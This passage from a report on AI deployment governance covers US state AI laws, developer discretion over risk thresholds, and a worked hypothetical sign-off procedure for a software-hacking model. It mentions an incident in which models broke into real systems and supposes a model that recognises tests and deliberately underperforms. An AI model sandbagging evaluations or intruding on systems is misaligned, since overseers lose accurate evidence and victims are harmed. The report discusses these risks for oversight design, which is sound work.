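Outside review can also uncover evidence by accident. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases of its models breaking into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting transcripts for METR found a set they had missed, which contained the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

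### What state laws require

Three US state laws add some outside control. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)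 by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

These duties make the decision process more visible but leave most of its content to the company. A developer has to publish a framework, but it can use a verbal rating instead of a probability. The audits may be more demanding, though auditors will struggle to check a judgment if nobody recorded who made it and why.

### Why developers keep discretion

One of Anthropic's two reasons for not binding itself to stricter rules is that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. This is a good reason to avoid a purely mechanical rule, since developers have no past catastrophes from which to set a cut-off, and a test can become too easy within months. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

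Its second reason is competition. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic now argues that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. That may justify releasing a model despite some risk, but not being vague about how large the risk is. Anthropic accepts part of this point, since its policy promises to acknowledge significant risks even when other companies' models pose them too.

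Critics object that the companies still largely assess themselves, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. The companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic introduced the third version of its policy in February 2026 and had updated it four times by July, including a revision to its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects companies to change thresholds that their models cross without causing harm, but wants them to honour the old ones anyway.

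Holding a company to a badly worded threshold could waste effort on the wrong danger. But if the company rewrites the threshold after seeing a model's results, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has improved the definition or avoided an inconvenient verdict. Anthropic publishes old versions of its thresholds and a log of changes, so outsiders can at least check whether the new model would have received a different verdict under the earlier wording.

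## Designing the sign-off for an AI deployment

Suppose a company called Alder has trained a model, Heron, that writes and repairs software. Heron also finds security flaws, so criminals could use it to attack other companies. Alder wants to start selling access in five weeks. It could use the methods described so far for its sign-off, which records the decision to allow the sale and the reasons for that decision. Each step below has some support from fields such as dam safety, hiring or forecasting, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on AI releases.

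### Setting the limit first

Alder's board decides how much risk it will accept before anyone estimates Heron's. Nobody had done this on Montserrat, so a risk estimate didn't require any particular action. Other industries have numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, not for how likely it is to cause harm.

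A limit on harm must be tied to an observable event. Alder's board chooses "Within a year of release, criminals use Heron in an attack that costs the victims at least $100 million." The board would accept a 20% chance of this because it expects Heron to save customers far more by repairing flaws. That is a value judgment, and the victims might disagree. In aviation, the regulator sets the limit rather than the companies.

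The board then halves its limit to 10% as a safety margin. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act, requires such a margin. The margin should take into account, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. If events that Alder's earlier panels gave a 4% chance had happened 8% of the time, halving the limit would make sense. Without such a record, the board can only guess how large the margin should be.

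Alder also adopts a lower limit of 1%, following the nuclear industry, which uses two limits. Below 1%, it can release Heron without further safeguards. Between 1% and 10%, it must first add every safeguard whose cost isn't clearly out of proportion to the risk it removes. These limits apply only to cyberattacks that cause financial losses. A 10% chance of helping someone start an epidemic would be far too high, so that danger needs its own limit.

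The limit applies to Heron's total risk, not to how much riskier it is than an earlier model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that comparisons with a moving baseline can let the total rise unnoticed. If each release may be up to 2 percentage points riskier than the one before, six releases can raise the total risk from 1% to 13% without breaking the rule.

### Separate dimensions and assessors

The European Commission's chapter lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Alder gives each risk to a different team and has a fifth team assess Heron's benefits. To limit the halo effect, the teams don't see each other's conclusions until they have finished. The evidence for scoring dimensions separately comes mainly from hiring and from assessments of violent offenders,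 so it is a guess that engineers reading test results benefit as much.

The cyberattack team describes three ways in which criminals could use Heron. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who warned that many risk models may give only a lower bound because they leave out some possible scenarios. The team therefore adds "any other way" to its list. If an expert gives the three scenarios 3% in total and everything else 2%, leaving out the last item would reduce the estimate from 5% to 3%.

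### Collecting private estimates

Three outside experts then estimate the risk of a cyberattack. Nadia tests the security of AI products, Erik sets prices for cyber insurance, and Joan investigates ransomware attacks. A real panel would need more people, but using three keeps the arithmetic short.

Each expert reads the team's report and answers alone. Alder first asks for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the cost of the most expensive attack in which criminals use Heron during its first year. It then asks for the probability that this cost will reach $100 million, so that the organisers can check the two answers against each other. An expert whose 95% quantile is $40 million has put the chance of a cost above $40 million at 5% at most, so a stated probability of 10% for $100 million would contradict that. The organisers can ask the expert to resolve the contradiction before anyone else sees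 the figures.

### Testing the experts within days

Alder can run a new test whenever it likes, so it doesn't have to wait months for the answers to its seed questions. It could ask:

| Seed question | When the answer is available |
|---|---|
| What percentage of 80 hacking tasks that Heron has never attempted will it solve? | Next day |
| What percentage of 200 newly found software flaws will it repair correctly? | Next day |
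| In how many of 500 attempts will outside testers get it to write working malware? | Three days |
| How many hours will the fastest tester need to get past its safeguards? | Within a week |
| How many of 5,000 trial customers will Alder suspend for suspected hacking in the first week? | One week |
| How many new victims will ransomware groups name on their websites next week? | One week |

Someone outside the panel has to run the tests, and the experts must answer the questions before the results exist. Alder needs about 15 questions, and they shouldn't all be about Heron's abilities.

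Skill at forecasting test results may not carry over to forecasting catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses a 2022 tournament with 169 specialists and superforecasters, 38 of whose questions now have known answers. The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, so the better short-term forecasters were neither more nor less worried than the others. This doesn't show that skill fails to carry over, because nobody knows the right answers to the long-term questions. But it does mean that weighting such a large group by accuracy would hardly have changed its estimate of the risk. In a panel of three, weights can change the estimate a lot, but whether they raise or lower it depends largely on who is on the panel.

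Seed questions are more clearly useful for finding errors that the whole panel shares. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a forecasting contest that began in 2021. Forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%. A wider safety margin can allow for a shared error like this, which weighting the experts differently can't correct.

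Alder therefore adds a rule before the test. If three or more of the 15 true answers fall outside the panel's pooled 90% ranges on the dangerous side, the limit drops from 10% to 5%. If the ranges were sound and the questions independent, this would happen by chance about 4% of the time. In this example, only one answer does, so the limit stays at 10%.

The organisers should also compare the experts with a simple rule that extends the recent trend. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than such a rule. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the rule either. A panel that can't beat the rule on test scores may still have knowledge about criminals that the rule doesn't include, but Alder would have no evidence of it.

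### Discussing the reasons

The first answers are 1%, 4% and 40%. A facilitator shows them without names and asks what could explain the gap. It turns out that all three experts see about a 50% chance of a $100 million attack if criminals find a reliable way past Heron's safeguards, and almost none if they don't. They disagree about whether criminals will find one. After the discussion, they answer again in private:

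| Expert | Criminals get past the safeguards | A $100 million attack follows | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Erik | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Joan | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The discussion has hardly reduced the disagreement, but Alder now knows which test to run. NRC advises organisations to collect data whenever they can instead of asking experts. Alder can hire people to attack the safeguards, but it can't safely test what criminals would do afterwards.

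This is a better reason for the discussion than hoping it will make estimates more accurate. Dalkey's experiment with students did little to support that hope, and we can also only guess whether specialists gain more from discussion than students do.

### Pooling by a rule fixed beforehand

Suppose Alder had to decide now. The seed questions have given Nadia a weight of 0.6, Erik 0.3 and Joan 0.1. The pooled estimate is then 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 5.1%. With equal weights it is (1% + 5% + 30%) / 3 = 12%. Other rules give other results:

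| Pooling rule | Pooled estimate | Compared with the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 12% | Above |
| Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 5.1% | Below |
| The same weights in reverse order | 19.6% | Above |
| Median | 5% | Below |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 5.3% | Below |

The choice of rule decides whether Alder can sell Heron, even though nobody has changed their mind about it. Joan's answer accounts for 10 of the 12 percentage points in the equally weighted estimate. If Nadia's and Erik's weights stay in a two-to-one ratio, the estimate crosses the limit when Joan's weight reaches about 28%. Replacing one or two seed questions could easily change her weight that much.

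Anyone who sees the estimates before choosing how to combine them can pick the rule that gives the decision they want. Alder therefore has to write down the rule when it sets the limit. Performance weighting has done better than equal weighting in tests on quantities, but those tests don't cover probabilities of rare misuse. Equal weighting ensures that one expert's warning still counts even if that expert did badly on a few test questions. Alder's rule is that the combined estimate must be below the limit under both weightings. This is stricter than using either weighting alone, and it also shows when the decision depends on the weights.

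### Making and recording the decision

At 12%, Heron fails, so the European Commission's chapter requires Alder to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. Alder gives access only to customers whose identity it has checked. It also pays outside testers to attack the safeguards for two weeks, who find two reliable ways past them. Alder blocks both, and a second group of testers finds no others.

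The same experts see these results and give new estimates of 1%, 3% and 11%. The equally weighted result is now 5% and the performance-weighted result is 2.6%. Under its rules, Alder can hold another round only when there is important new evidence, and it can't change the experts or the weights. Without these limits, Alder could repeat the exercise until Heron passed.

Because 5% is between the two limits, Alder also has to add any safeguard with a reasonable cost. It decides to keep Heron's strongest hacking functions from new accounts for 30 days. The other teams' results are within their limits too. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable overall. Some industries let a lower risk in one place offset a higher one elsewhere. Alder doesn't allow this, because a lower risk of manipulation doesn't help the victims of a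 cyberattack.

The chief executive then approves the release. The record contains the limits, everyone's first and later estimates, the seed questions and scores, the pooling rule and the reasons for the decision. Joan still puts the risk above the limit, so the record also includes her dissent. Managers may prefer to record less, since a written warning could be used against the company in court. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested legal protection for people and organisations that disclose risks in good faith.

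Following the European Commission's chapter, the record also lists the changes that would invalidate the justification. For Heron, such a change could be a published method for bypassing the safeguards or a new tool that lets the model act on other companies' systems.

### Learning from past releases

A year later, the organisers score the forecasts. If there has been no $100 million attack, this tells them very little. The same is true of rarer disasters, even after many releases. If every release carries the same risk and the outcomes are independent, the chances of 50 releases without a disaster are:

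| Risk of a disaster per release | Chance of none in 50 releases |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

Fifty safe releases would be fairly strong evidence against a risk of 5%, but they would hardly help distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. To rule out a risk of 1% or more with 95% confidence, Alder would need 299 releases in a row without a disaster. At six releases a year, that would take about 50 years. By then, its models would have little in common with Heron, so the early successes would be weak evidence about the newest model. Alder also can't learn what would have happened with models it never released.

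The panel can learn more from frequent events than from rare ones. It can forecast how many accounts Alder will suspend each month, how often people will get past the safeguards and how many attacks will cost more than $1 million. If the panel expected four such attacks and there were 15, its estimate for much larger ones would be worth re-examining. Murray and colleagues make a similar case for numerical predictions. If a panel forecasts a tenfold rise in damage and it doesn't happen, reviewers can find the error, whereas a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

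### Employees, deadlines and unreliable tests

Alder's employees know Heron better than any outsider, but many own shares whose value may rise when Heron goes on sale. NRC tells experts that they speak for themselves and not for their employers, which is sound advice but doesn't remove the financial interest. Alder therefore uses employees as resource experts and leaves them out of the pooled estimate.

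Ignoring employees' opinions would still be wasteful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and see the same data often disagree widely about risk. An outsider can collect employees' estimates anonymously and give them to the board alongside the panel's. If employees put the risk at 25% and the panel at 5%, the board needs to find out what the panel missed.

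A launch date pressures everyone to skip the second round or stop arguing. Alder can reduce that pressure by setting the limits, choosing the experts and training them while Heron is still in development. The remaining work then takes two or three weeks, plus time for any further tests. If the panel hasn't finished by the launch date, the release has to wait, and the manager responsible for sales can't overrule that. Waiting can do harm, such as when Heron could repair a flaw that criminals are already using. In that case, Alder can give the affected companies access first.

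A model that behaves differently when tested is a harder problem. Suppose Heron recognises a hacking test and deliberately does badly. An expert who correctly expected it to be dangerous will then score poorly on the seed questions, and one who underestimated the danger will be given more weight. Seed questions based on real use, such as the number of customers suspended in a trial, are less vulnerable to this. The panel should also estimate separately how much more often Heron will misbehave in real use than in tests. It can check that estimate in a trial with a few thousand customers, although the trial may miss rare behaviour.

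Alder shouldn't replace the experts with Heron or a closely related model. Jackson and colleagues warn of circular reasoning when AI systems estimate the risks of systems like themselves, because the estimates could be biased in the same way as the behaviour under review.

Fast progress also makes a good sign-off out of date. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should trigger updates between scheduled ones. Alder's list of conditions does this if someone is responsible for watching for them and has the authority to suspend access.

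### Binding rule or executive discretion?

Alder's chief executive could treat the 10% limit as advice. One argument for this is that the pooled estimate is too imprecise to settle the decision alone, since no panel can distinguish a risk of 9.9% from one of 10.1%. The assessors may also have missed an important benefit or danger, and someone has to be able to respond to it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still reasonably choose differently, because they value security and innovation differently.

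One argument for a binding rule is that the board can settle how to weigh risks against benefits when it sets the limit, before it knows whether the limit will stop a profitable product. A chief executive who weighs them again just before the launch does so when the pressure is greatest. If the company waives the limit whenever it would block a launch, outsiders learn nothing from its existence.

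A binding rule gives people a reason to manipulate its inputs. An expert who wants Heron on the market and knows the limit can answer 9% to stay under it. Alder could keep the limit from the panel until the final estimates are in, after giving a dated copy to an outside auditor. But then the limit can't be public beforehand, and a public limit makes it easier to hold the company to account.

Discretion is much easier to justify for stopping a release than for allowing one. Alder could let its chief executive block a model that passes, but require an independent body's consent to release one that fails. It would have to publish the reasons for every override. This reflects the evidence on formulas and overall judgments, which supports departing from a formula only when it leaves out a decisive fact.

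If the panel tends to overestimate risks, this arrangement will lead Alder to hold back useful models, and customers will be left with flaws that Heron could have repaired. More discretion may be worth the risk when insurance can cover the losses. But if a wrong decision leads to an epidemic or the loss of control over a model, nobody can correct it afterwards, so the limit should be binding for those risks.

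### When a simpler procedure is enough

Most releases don't need all of this. NRC suggests matching the effort to the issue's importance for safety, the variety of technical subjects involved and how much experts disagree. Suppose Alder later makes a smaller version of Heron that does worse on every dangerous task and has the same safeguards. A mechanical rule could approve releasing a model if all its scores are lower and nothing else has changed.

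The comparison should be with Heron, which went through the full procedure, not with Alder's latest release. Otherwise, Alder could make a long series of small changes without a full assessment. The European Commission's chapter sets lighter duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the chapter was published.

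Alder can also stop early if the first estimates are all far below the limit. If they are 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%, no weighted average can exceed 1%, so seed questions for setting weights are unnecessary. A short discussion is still useful to check that everyone understood the question. If all the estimates are far above the limit, Alder should work on the safeguards before it asks the panel again.

### Signs of a structured sign-off in name only

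A company can follow every step on paper after it has already decided to release. A reviewer who has access to the record should look for these signs:

- The company set or changed its limit after the first test results came in.
- Nobody can name a result that would have stopped the release.
- The record contains only final estimates, so a reader can't tell who changed their mind or why.
- The organisers questioned people who gave high estimates but not those who gave low ones, as Anthropic did in its survey of employees.
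- The answer scale is too coarse to show whether the risk is below the limit, a problem that the same survey had.
- The company used a different pooling rule for its last model and hasn't explained the change.
- The reports on separate dimensions share the same authors or the same sentences.
- The experts could look up the answers to the seed questions, or nobody scored them.
- Estimates for one model after another fall just below the limit. A company whose last eight results were all between 8% and 10% may have been adjusting its inputs until each model passed.
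- The launch date was public before the panel met, and nothing in the plan allowed for a delay.
- Nobody has compared last year's forecasts with what happened.
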